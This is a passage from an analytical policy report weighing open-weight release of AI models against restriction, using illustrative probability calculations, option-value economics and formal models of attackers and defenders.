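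A competitor can also copy a closed model without breaking in, by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model this way (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). Its science adviser had made a broader accusation in April against mainly Chinese entities, according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). If the July accusation is right, abilities that Anthropic kept on its own servers are now partly available in a model that anyone can download. Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. It is unknown how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3, and a capable laboratory might have reached the same level without it a few months later.

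### How excluded countries and customers respond

Countries shut out of a technology often develop it themselves. British scientists had helped develop the atomic bomb during the war, but in 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. The British government decided within months to make its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Ministers also wanted a bomb for prestige, so exclusion was probably one of several causes.

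The same difficulty affects the evidence on China. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes how China narrowed the United States' lead from as much as five years to a few months. American chip controls may have hastened this, but China's government and companies had strong reasons to catch up anyway. Exclusion explains even less about why Chinese developers publish their weights. Publishing wins customers from more expensive American models, which would be worth doing whether or not Washington controlled chips. Chinese developers would plausibly gain less from publishing if equally good American models were free to download, but nobody has tested this.

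Customers might also turn to open models because a government can cut off closed ones, as one did with Fable 5 in June. American companies used more Chinese open models in 2026, but Axios attributes this to price. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, likewise told Forlini that he wanted Chinese models to "apply some price pressure". Fear of being cut off may well matter more to foreign governments than to American start-ups, but that is still conjecture.

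### Calculating the effect of each mistake on the other

No country has gone from an open release through a disaster to permanent control, or from restriction to a disaster with a leaked model, so every number below is illustrative. Suppose that open release adds a 4% chance each year of a disaster. Half of such disasters lead a government to centralise power in an emergency, and a fifth of those governments never give it up. Then

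0.04 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.004,

so openness causes lock-in with a probability of 0.4% a year, or about 4% over ten years.

For restriction, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it leads to a theft or a rival model that would not otherwise exist, and that half of these become public. A public model then causes a disaster at a rate of 4% a year until it stops being dangerous, which takes five years on average. The formula c/(c + h), with c = 0.04 and h = 0.2, gives a one in six chance of disaster for each such model. Then

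0.10 × 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.0083,

so restriction causes a disaster with a probability of 0.83% a year. If governments respond to these disasters in the same way, they add 0.083% a year of lock-in. Restriction can also entrench a ruler or company directly. If that has a 2.5% chance of happening each year, and a fifth of cases are permanent, it adds another 0.5%.

| Yearly probability | Release | Restriction |
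|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 4% | 0.83% |
| Lock-in without a disaster | 0% | 0.5% |
| Lock-in after a disaster | 0.4% | 0.083% |
| Lock-in in total | 0.4% | 0.58% |

Someone who ignored the links between the two mistakes would compare a 4% chance of disaster with a 0.5% chance of lock-in, and would favour release if one lock-in was worse than eight disasters. With the links included, release adds 3.17 percentage points of disaster risk and prevents only 0.18 points of lock-in risk, so one lock-in has to be worse than about 17 disasters to justify release. In this example, the links weaken the case for release more than the case for restriction, because emergency centralisation cancels most of the protection against lock-in that openness was meant to give.

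The next table shows the results of halving and doubling each assumption in turn. Each entry is the number of disasters that one lock-in must outweigh for release to be the better choice, so a high number favours restriction.

| Assumption | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster under release: 4% a year | 4 | Release worse on both counts |
| Disasters that lead to emergency centralisation: 50% | 9 | Release worse on both counts |
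| Direct entrenchment under restriction: 2.5% a year | Release worse on both counts | 5 |
| Theft or a new rival under restriction: 10% a year | 25 | 9 |
| Control that becomes permanent: 20% | 35 | 9 |

The comparison depends most on the two original risks, the chance of disaster under release and the chance of direct entrenchment. Of the links between them, the government's response to a disaster matters most. If about 80% of disasters led to emergency centralisation, rather than half, release would cause more lock-in than restriction as well as more disasters. If only a quarter did, a lock-in would have to be worse than 9 disasters, rather than 17, for release to be the better choice. That is close to the figure when the two risks are treated as separate.

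Halving and doubling understates the uncertainty about permanence, since estimates of 0.2% and 40% are both defensible. At 40%, one lock-in has to outweigh 9 disasters, and at 0.2% about 1,700. These figures also assume that emergency control is as likely to become permanent as any other kind. A government that has just taken over the police and the data centres may be harder to remove than a company with a large market share. If a third of emergency centralisations became permanent and the share for direct entrenchment stayed at a fifth, release would again be worse on both counts.

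## Calculating the value of waiting when both mistakes may be permanent

So far, this report has treated release or restriction as a one-time choice, but a developer can also keep a model closed for now and decide next year. Waiting looks safer because the developer can still release the model later, but can't undo a release. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason when the company postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

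The argument is sound if the only downside of waiting is delay, but it is much weaker if a ruler or company could entrench itself during the wait. Economists have studied both situations for fifty years, mostly using forests and pollution as examples.

### The irreversibility effect

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who are unsure how much people will value the forests might use their best estimate of the average. Henry showed that this leads them to cut down forests too often, even if they have no dislike of risk, because they can act on what they learn later only if the forest is still standing. Arrow and Fisher reached the same conclusion independently, and economists call it the irreversibility effect.

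The same reasoning applies to a model whose safety is uncertain. Suppose that a model is dangerous with probability 0.2, and that opening it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 30 if it is not. Opening it now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

That is better than never opening it, which is worth 0. But suppose the developer can wait a year, find out for certain whether the model is dangerous, and open it only if it is safe. Gains a year away count for 0.9 of present ones, so waiting is worth

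0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2.

These numbers are illustrative. Waiting is worth more because the developer avoids the loss of 30 and gives up only a tenth of the gain.

Economists measure this advantage in two ways, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets out both in a two-period model. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. A developer who waited but learned nothing would open the model next year anyway, for 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the quasi-option value is 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, instead compared the best result when waiting is possible with the best result when the choice is now or never. Their option value is 7.2 − 2 = 5.2. The difference of 0.2 is the value lost by waiting a year without learning anything.

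*Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that the two measures were equivalent, but later work corrected this. The difference can change a decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so starting it now is worth 1. If values next year count for 0.8 of present ones, the quasi-option value is only 0.4, and someone who compared only that with the 1 from starting now would go ahead. But someone who waits can still do the project next year, which is worth 0.8 even if they learn nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 in total, which makes it the better choice.

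Few researchers have measured how large these values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more. The same may well be true of AI, where estimates of the probability and size of each harm differ by far more than any reasonable adjustment for the value of waiting.

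### When waiting leaves a real choice

Waiting has this extra value only if the developer will learn something useful and can still act on it. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, adds from earlier work on investment that the right to act later must be credible and the possible loss in the meantime must be limited.

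In 2019 OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, would help people commit crimes such as phishing. It published larger and larger versions over nine months, and OpenAI (2024) says it released the full weights after observing no significant misuse. By waiting, the company learned something and could still choose whether to release the full model, although how people used the smaller versions is weak evidence about larger ones.

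In 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API and argued that it was safer to "broaden access over time" than to publish a model it couldn't withdraw. It also said that selling access would help pay for its research. By March 2024 it had published other models, but not GPT-3's weights. OpenAI kept the option to release them, but had commercial reasons not to. Because the developer controls that option, other people benefit from it only if the developer's interests lead it to release the model when release would be good for them.

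Some things also can't be learned by waiting. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the irreversibility effect may fail when information comes only from carrying out part of a project, which economists call dependent learning. A developer can test a closed model for dangerous abilities and study how customers misuse it, but it can't fully observe what thousands of outsiders would do with the weights, or whether defenders would gain more from them than attackers. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that there is a limit to what a company can learn in a laboratory.

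A developer that waits benefits from other people's discoveries. If Alibaba had kept its model closed a few months longer, it could have tested the training recipe that Muennighoff and colleagues used on that model. But researchers will keep inventing such methods, so a developer that waits until no surprises remain will never release its model.

### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

A government that postpones a carbon tax keeps its money and its choices, but waiting is also dangerous because greenhouse gases accumulate in the meantime. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that such a problem involves two irreversibilities with opposite effects. Money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but there is also reason to act early because accumulated pollution can't be removed quickly.

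Pindyck's numerical example concerns a factory or region that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and could stop for good at a cost of $2 billion. The pollutant disappears at a rate of 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. With no uncertainty, stopping is worthwhile once each ton in the environment does $16 of damage a year. If the damage per ton varies unpredictably by about 20% a year, the threshold doubles to $32, because the damage might fall after the government has spent the money. With 40% variation, the threshold is about $60. If each ton did $20 of damage a year, waiting would therefore be better under Pindyck's calculation, even though stopping would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The threshold is lower for a longer-lasting pollutant, because each year of delay does more lasting damage.

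Whether Pindyck's mathematics favors open release depends on which act is hard to reverse and what builds up in the meantime. Publishing weights resembles spending the $2 billion, because nobody can undo it, and entrenched control that grows while models stay closed resembles the accumulating pollutant. But a government might also find a ban on open release hard to repeal, and copies of dangerous models accumulate while it delays the ban.

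Models that include both irreversibilities give mixed results:

- Charles Kolstad found in the 1990s that if pollution is permanent and controls cost nothing to reverse, faster learning is a reason to pollute less now. If the money spent on controls can't be fully recovered, the effect could go either way.
- Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, found that the result depends on the cost of cleaning up. If controls are cheap, society can afford to pollute more now because it can easily adopt them later. If controls are expensive, it should pollute less than it would if nothing were irreversible.
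- Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the amount of pollution instead of the damage per ton. When this uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities pull against each other with no simple result. When it is large enough, society should cut emissions at once.
- In a simplified climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and a high risk of sudden change favour acting early.

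More uncertainty favours delay in Pindyck's result and immediate action in Saphores and Carr's, because the two results concern different kinds of uncertainty. In Saphores and Carr's model, damage rises faster than the amount of pollution, so wider swings in the amount raise the average damage. If the harm from concentrated power also grows faster than the power itself, uncertainty about how quickly a company or government will gain power is a reason to act sooner.

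Economists disagree about how general the irreversibility effect is when people can choose how much to commit, such as how many trees to fell. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds widely and that the known exceptions are special cases. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences always produces such caution. This dispute matters less for published weights, because a developer either publishes a given model or does not. The original result is secure for all-or-nothing choices like this, but it assumes that only going ahead is irreversible.

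### Adding entrenchment to the example

Suppose that during the year of waiting there is a probability e that a ruler or company becomes entrenched. This costs 30, the same as releasing a dangerous model, and ends the choice because the new power-holder won't allow the release. Suppose also, for now, that releasing the model at once would prevent this entirely. Waiting is then worth

7.2(1 − e) − 30e = 7.2 − 37.2e.

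Waiting is worth less than opening now, which has a value of 2, once e exceeds 5.2/37.2, or about 14%. If e is lower, the common advice to wait is right, even though waiting could be disastrous.

The 14% figure depends on the developer knowing for certain after a year whether the model is dangerous, but real tests are sometimes wrong. The next table is based on a test that is equally accurate for safe and dangerous models, and a developer who makes the best use of the result.

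| Share of models the test gets right | Value of waiting if e is zero | Opening now is better if e exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 11% |
| 80% | 4.7 | 8% |
| 70% | 3.4 | 4% |
| 60% | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0% |

A test that is right half the time is no better than tossing a coin, so the developer would ignore it and waiting would only delay the gain. Tests of AI models probably miss dangers more often than they raise false alarms, because other people can keep improving a model after its release. If a test misses half of all dangerous models but never flags a safe one as dangerous, waiting is worth 4.5 and the threshold is 7%.

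The value of waiting also depends on how long it takes to learn whether release is safe. Suppose that the chance of entrenchment is 2.5% a year, the gain from a safe release shrinks by a tenth each year, and the developer gets the answer only at the end of the wait. Waiting is worth 6.3 if the answer comes after one year, 3.2 if it comes after three and 1.9 if it comes after four. A developer who expects a clear answer within months can therefore accept a fair amount of entrenchment risk. If the plan is to wait until "we understand these systems", the developer needs either a much lower risk or some idea of how long that will take.

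### Counting only the difference that release makes

The assumption that release prevents entrenchment is far too generous. Publishing weights doesn't give anyone chips or remove a president who controls the courts. If the chance of entrenchment is e after waiting and r after release, waiting is the better choice when

30(e − r) + 7.2e < 5.2.

The first term is the extra entrenchment that waiting causes. The second term is included because entrenchment also ends the chance to open the model later.

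Suppose e is 20%, well above the 14% threshold. If release would lower the risk only to 15%, opening now is worth 2 − 30 × 0.15 = −2.5, while waiting is worth −0.24. Waiting is still better, although both options now have a negative value. If release would lower the risk to 5%, opening now is worth 0.5 and becomes the better choice. Opening now is better than waiting only if release lowers the risk by more than about 12.5 percentage points.

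Any single model is unlikely to do that when a rival will probably publish something similar within months. The difference could be much larger for a government deciding whether to allow open release at all. The same 20% estimate might therefore justify permitting releases without giving any particular developer a reason to hurry.

In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Dario Amodei said his main fear was that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more deeply. But he considered it irrelevant whether that government's models had open weights, and thought the most dangerous one might be a secret model built for an army. If he is right, e and r are almost equal for this kind of entrenchment, and even a large risk of it is no argument for release. Supporters of open weights usually have a different danger in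 mind, such as a few companies controlling everyone else's access to AI, which release could plausibly do more to prevent.

Release can also increase the risk of entrenchment. If half of dangerous releases led a government to centralise power, and a fifth of those governments never gave it up, releasing a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous would add 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2% to r. That lowers the value of opening now from 2 to 1.4.

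### How permanence changes the threshold

The example assigns a harm of 30 to both mistakes, but a permanent mistake would do much more harm than a temporary one. At a discount rate of 2%, the total harm from a mistake that never ends is 26 times that from one that does the same harm each year but lasts two years on average. If the two-year mistake has a harm of 30, the permanent one has a harm of 780. The table shows the probability of entrenchment above which releasing now is better than waiting, again assuming that release would prevent entrenchment and that waiting a year would reveal the truth.

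| | Entrenchment lasts two years | Entrenchment is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm from a dangerous release lasts two years** | 14% | 0.7% |
| **Harm from a dangerous release is permanent** | Waiting is always better | 20% |

The upper right cell represents what many advocates of openness believe, that society recovers from misuse but not from tyranny. On that view, reducing the chance of entrenchment by less than one percentage point is enough to justify opening now. If entrenchment lasts fifty years on average rather than forever, the loss is 390 and the threshold is still only 1.3%. The lower left cell represents the opposite belief, that society can recover from a monopoly but not from a pandemic.

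If both mistakes are permanent, the threshold is close to 20%, which is also the probability that the model is dangerous. The two are close because, when both losses are equal and very large, the gain of 10 hardly matters, and the developer should choose whichever course is less likely to end in disaster. Permanence is then no reason to favor either course, since both mistakes are permanent.

Suppose that e is equally likely to be 2% or 38%. If nobody can tell which until it is too late, waiting is worth exactly as much as if e were certainly 20%, so this uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about the model, is no extra reason to wait. But if the developer could find out in time, it would open the model at once if e were 38% and wait if e were 2%. This would be worth 4.2 on average, more than twice the value of opening now without knowing. A reliable early warning of entrenchment would therefore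 be valuable even to someone who wants to keep the model closed. Unfortunately, people may recognise entrenchment only after they can no longer reverse it.

### Who should have to prove their case

Developers and governments rarely agree on the probabilities, so they need a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal, wants that default to be openness. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, he argues that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He counts mass casualties or comparable harm as catastrophic, but not fraud or ordinary failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, though he thought one eventually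 would.

The opposite view is that people who want to publish a powerful model should show that it is safe enough. This view has support in international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states are obliged to regulate AI, relying on the precautionary principle, which holds roughly that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. Lawyers first applied the principle to the environment and have since extended it to public health and dangerous technologies.

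In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein objected that a strong version of this principle can forbid every option, because doing nothing has risks too. The open letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026 makes a similar objection about AI, saying that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe" because outsiders can't see all the ways they fail (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the 235 companies that signed it profit from open models, but the objection is correct. If restriction can also be a permanent mistake, putting the whole burden of proof on release assumes what is in dispute.

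A burden of proof can also lead to losses when the evidence is weak. In the example, opening the model is better than never opening it when the probability of danger is below 25%. A government that blocked only models at least 75% likely to be dangerous would allow the release of one with a 50% chance, which has an expected loss of 10. If it instead required developers to prove that the chance was below 5%, it would block a model with a 10% chance, whose release has an expected gain of 6. The further a rule is from the 25% threshold, the more it needs some other justification, such as a large difference in entrenchment.

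Amodei would require tests of all sufficiently capable models, so that there is evidence before anyone argues about where the burden lies. Fortune (2026) reports that he later criticised the choice between regulation and wide distribution as a false one. Testing could settle much of the argument about misuse, but it won't show how a government or company will use its power if the model stays closed.

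It is probably fairest to place each burden of proof on whoever has the relevant information and stands to gain. A developer knows its model best, so it should show what the model can do after a determined outsider has retrained it. A government or company that wants the model kept closed should show that the danger is real, that attackers lack a good substitute, and that the restriction won't leave it with powers nobody can remove. Buytaert's second condition already covers substitutes. His test would be more balanced if advocates who cite reduced entrenchment as a benefit of release also had to show that publishing the model would meaningfully reduce it.

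### Choosing without probabilities

A rough range is sometimes enough to decide whether to wait. In the original example, if everyone agrees that waiting a year adds between 1% and 10% to the chance of entrenchment, they should wait, because the whole range is below 14%. If the range is 5% to 40%, the calculation can't show whether they should wait. The OECD chapter notes that waiting may still help in such a case if it gives people better information about the probabilities.

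Decision theorists have also proposed rules that use no probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Under the regret rule, or minimax regret, they work out how far each option falls short of the best option in each situation, then choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies both rules to the original example, again assuming that release prevents entrenchment.

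| Situation | Result of opening now | Result of waiting | Regret from opening now | Regret from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model, no entrenchment | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous model, no entrenchment | −30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Safe model, entrenchment if it stays closed | 10 | −30 | 0 | 40 |
| Dangerous model, entrenchment if it stays closed | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst figure** | **−30** | **−30** | **30** | **40** |

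The worst-case rule ranks the options equally, because both can end in a loss of 30. The regret rule favours opening now, because waiting could lead to entrenchment and also forgo the gain of 10 from a safe release. If the loss from entrenchment were 25 instead of 30, the worst-case rule would favour waiting, since −25 is better than −30. The regret rule would still favour opening, since the largest possible regret would be 30 for opening and 35 for waiting.

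Neither rule seems a good way to make the whole decision. Both give the same result whether the chance of entrenchment is one in two or one in a million, so the choice depends on which disasters someone includes in the table. Adding a pandemic with a loss of 1,000 to the results of release makes both rules favor waiting, while adding an eternal dictatorship with a loss of 2,000 to the results of waiting makes them favor release. The rules are more useful for finding out which of the possible losses causes a disagreement.

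*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses a worst-case rule for a narrower purpose. In its model, a regulator has an estimate of how likely a technology is to be harmful, but doesn't know what the company developing it will learn or how much the company cares about harm to others. People learn both by waiting and by expanding the technology's use, and an expansion can't be reversed. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows because it knows of a danger, society benefits from that knowledge. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

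This is a strong argument for gradual expansion when a regulator distrusts a company's judgement. It applies better to a closed service, which can add customers gradually, than to openly released weights, which become available to everyone at once. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the only harm from delay is that people miss out on gains in the meantime. They consider that the technology may become safer while society waits, but not that somebody may use the wait to take permanent control, so their guarantee doesn't cover a limit on the speed of expansion whose enforcer can no longer be removed.

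## What formal models of AI release find

Keeping an AI model closed delays some people more than others. An intelligence agency may steal the weights or buy access through a front company, while a small hospital's security staff have to wait until someone publishes a similar model. Several recent mathematical models therefore treat attackers and defenders separately. Most of their inputs are assumptions, so they are more useful for identifying what a release decision depends on than for making the decision.

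### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies for a model that a laboratory has already built:

- **Controlled access:** the model stays on the laboratory's servers or behind some other gate.
- **Defender-first access:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set period.
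- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes immediately but trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes immediately with few safeguards.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminal groups, look for substitutes if the model stays closed and strip out the safeguards if it doesn't. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, so safeguards deter some of them. Defenders are the many separate organisations and programmers who protect systems. The welfare from a policy is

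W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where b is the yearly benefit, H the yearly harm and ρ the discount rate. I is a one-time charge for losses that persist because nobody can undo the policy. The yearly harm has two parts, opportunistic misuse and a part that grows with the adversaries' lead over defenders:

lead = Δ₀ + q_S X_S − (q_D + ηn) X_D.

Each X is 0 until that group has the model or a substitute, and 1 afterwards. Δ₀ is the starting lead, and q_S and q_D are what the model adds to each side's abilities. ηn is the extra protection from having many independent defenders, who know different programs and languages. Harm rises faster as the lead widens.

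Under controlled access, adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate λ_S a year and defenders at λ_D. Someone who gets access at time T keeps it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ in discounted years. Averaging over T gives

access time = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

This always increases with λ. Withholding therefore gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster, whatever the discount rate.

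Commey sets the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute (λ_S) at 0.95, the rate for defenders (λ_D) at 0.70, and the yearly discount rate (ρ) at 0.35. If the model is withheld, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and have 2.09 discounted years of access, while defenders wait 1.43 years and have 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups the maximum of 2.86, adding 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Adversaries' advantage in finding a substitute is modest, and defenders would still find one first 42% of the time.

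Which group gains more from release also changes over time. After t years, release adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected abilities. With the baseline values of q, 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, adversaries' gain is slightly larger after six months (0.68 against 0.67), but defenders' gain is larger after a year (0.47 against 0.43).

None of this shows that release is better. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so release gives them almost the full value of the model.

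### The threshold at which release overtakes control

To get a simple formula, Commey also studies a version in which harm is proportional to ability. Each unit of ability does α of harm a year in adversaries' hands and prevents β of harm in defenders' hands. Open release then beats control when

λ_S / (λ_S + ρ) > θ, or equivalently λ_S > ρθ / (1 − θ).

The left side of the first inequality is the share of the adversaries' discounted harm that would happen even if the model stayed closed. θ is the net yearly loss from release if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by αq_S, the yearly harm they could do with the model.

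If α and β are both 1 and everything else has its baseline value, safeguarded release adds yearly losses, compared with control, of 1.100 from harm by adversaries, 0.211 from opportunistic misuse and 0.133 from irreversibility. It also adds yearly gains of 0.260 in general benefits and 0.606 in protection. The net loss is 0.578, so θ is 0.578/1.100 = 0.53. The threshold is then 0.39 a year, which means release is better than control unless adversaries would need more than about 2.6 years on average to find a substitute.

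But if α is 2, so that a unit of ability does twice as much harm as it can prevent, the threshold rises to 1.13, and control is better at the baseline rate of 0.95. The ratio of α to β is probably different for software flaws and for viruses, and nobody has measured it for either. There may also be no threshold, because control is better at any λ_S if misuse is severe enough, and release is better at any λ_S if the benefits are large enough.

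### What the simulations found

The full version uses the curved harm function and calculates the best length for the defender-first period, up to two years. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, then repeated the runs with narrower and wider ranges for each input.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, widest ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
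| Defender-first access, 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. They depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges, but in almost a third with the widest.

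Opportunistic misuse affects the results more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries does. Control is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. The share falls only from 25.3% for the slowest quarter of adversaries to 12.9% for the fastest. Someone who argues for release because spies will get the model anyway therefore still has to account for opportunistic attackers who would not get it without release.

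A defender-first period gives a real head start only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the period lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

With the baseline μ of 2.5, the probability is 42% for a three-month period, 70% for a year and 72% for 1.72 years, so the second year adds almost nothing to the head start. The best period is still long because waiting also delays opportunistic misuse and the penalty for irreversibility. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), a full year gives only an 11% chance.

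### How the charge for irreversibility affects the result

In the baseline, I is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access. Commey acknowledges that control can also cause lasting losses, for example through political capture, and varies the value of I for controlled access from 0 to 0.65. Control is best in 25.8% of combinations when that value is in the lowest quarter of the range, but in only 12.7% when it is in the highest quarter.

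At the baseline, controlled access ranks third of the four policies even without a charge for irreversibility. The charge matters more for defender-first access, which keeps the model under control for a while. By Commey's formulas, immediate safeguarded release becomes the best policy if the charge on control exceeds about 0.11, or if the charges are removed from all four policies. The small lead of defender-first access at the baseline therefore depends on treating release as harder to reverse than control.

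A larger charge on release has the opposite effect, and controlled access would be best if the charge for safeguarded weights were above about 1.2, three times the baseline. Even the widest ranges stop at 0.90. But 1.2 equals only about two years of opportunistic misuse without safeguards, which is very little if the loss is a pandemic.

The discount rate of 35% a year, which Commey does not vary, is a more serious problem for anyone worried about permanent harm. At that rate, a loss ten years from now counts for only 3% as much as the same loss today. A permanent harm of 1 a year has a discounted total of 2.86, hardly more than the 2.70 for a harm of the same size that lasts fifty years on average.

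Suppose control has a 2.5% chance each year of entrenching someone who then does harm of 1 a year, and release would prevent this. The charge on control should then be 0.18 if entrenchment ends at a rate of 2.5% a year and 0.19 if it never ends. Either charge makes immediate release the best policy at the baseline, but permanence barely changes the charge. With a discount rate of 2%, the charge would be about 12 if entrenchment can end and 28 if it can't. The charge on open release might grow just as much, so the original ranking is little help in choosing between two permanent losses.

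### Release as a game between a laboratory, attackers and defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models only software attacks, but in more detail. In its 48-week game, a laboratory with a new model moves first and commits to one of three policies. Under public release, attackers and defenders both get the model immediately. Under pre-release, defenders get it immediately and attackers get it W weeks later. Under an embargo, neither side gets it during the game, and both keep using the previous generation.

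Attackers and defenders then race over up to three software flaws. Each side tries one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a fix. Users take another nine weeks to install the fix everywhere. An attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from a shipped fix. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users still unprotected.

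A step with a weekly success probability of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an attack, 0.31 for writing a fix and 0.37 for testing it, so each step would take about three to four weeks on average.

| | Attacker's model | Attack ready | Fix shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
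| Pre-release | Opus 4.6, the previous generation | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides have the new model, the attacker is usually ready to exploit a flaw before the defender ships a fix. Limiting the attacker to the old model for long enough usually reverses that order. The table covers a single flaw and excludes attacks developed by reverse-engineering fixes.

The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale) and defenders' welfare hardly changed (from −13.79 to −13.22). When only the defenders had Mythos Preview, their welfare rose to −9.47 and attacks fell to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the difference between the two sides' models rather than on how good the models are. With two flaws, the laboratory did best by giving defenders 24 weeks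 of exclusive access. Giving defenders access first was also best in 80% to 95% of the runs that varied the estimated abilities.

Those runs cover only part of the uncertainty. GPT-5.1 estimated the probabilities from benchmark results while role-playing five security experts. The cost to the laboratory of each week's delay is also an assumption, and the best period gets shorter as that cost rises. The 24 weeks are therefore an example of what the method produces, not a recommendation.

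The larger omission is that attackers in this game cannot get the new model, or a substitute, until the laboratory publishes it. If they found substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, they would have a 36% chance of having one before the 24 weeks ended. With an average wait of six months, roughly the current frontier gap in hacking, the chance would be 60%. The embargo also looks worse than many real restrictions would, because it excludes defenders as well as attackers.

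### How the best speed depends on the way people learn

Both of these models assume the planner knows from the start how dangerous the technology is. Economists who let that knowledge improve over time give conflicting advice, mainly because they disagree about where the knowledge comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn whether a disaster is coming by waiting, since each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. Some industries that adopt the technology cannot switch back, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In one example, with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology would also do more damage.

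*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people learn about harms by using the technology. The gain of 10 and loss of 30 from the earlier example of waiting can be applied to each of two years of use. If the first year reveals whether the technology is dangerous and the planner can then withdraw it, a first-year trial is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of danger, instead of 25%. At 40%, the expected loss of 6 in the first year equals the expected gain of 6 in the second.

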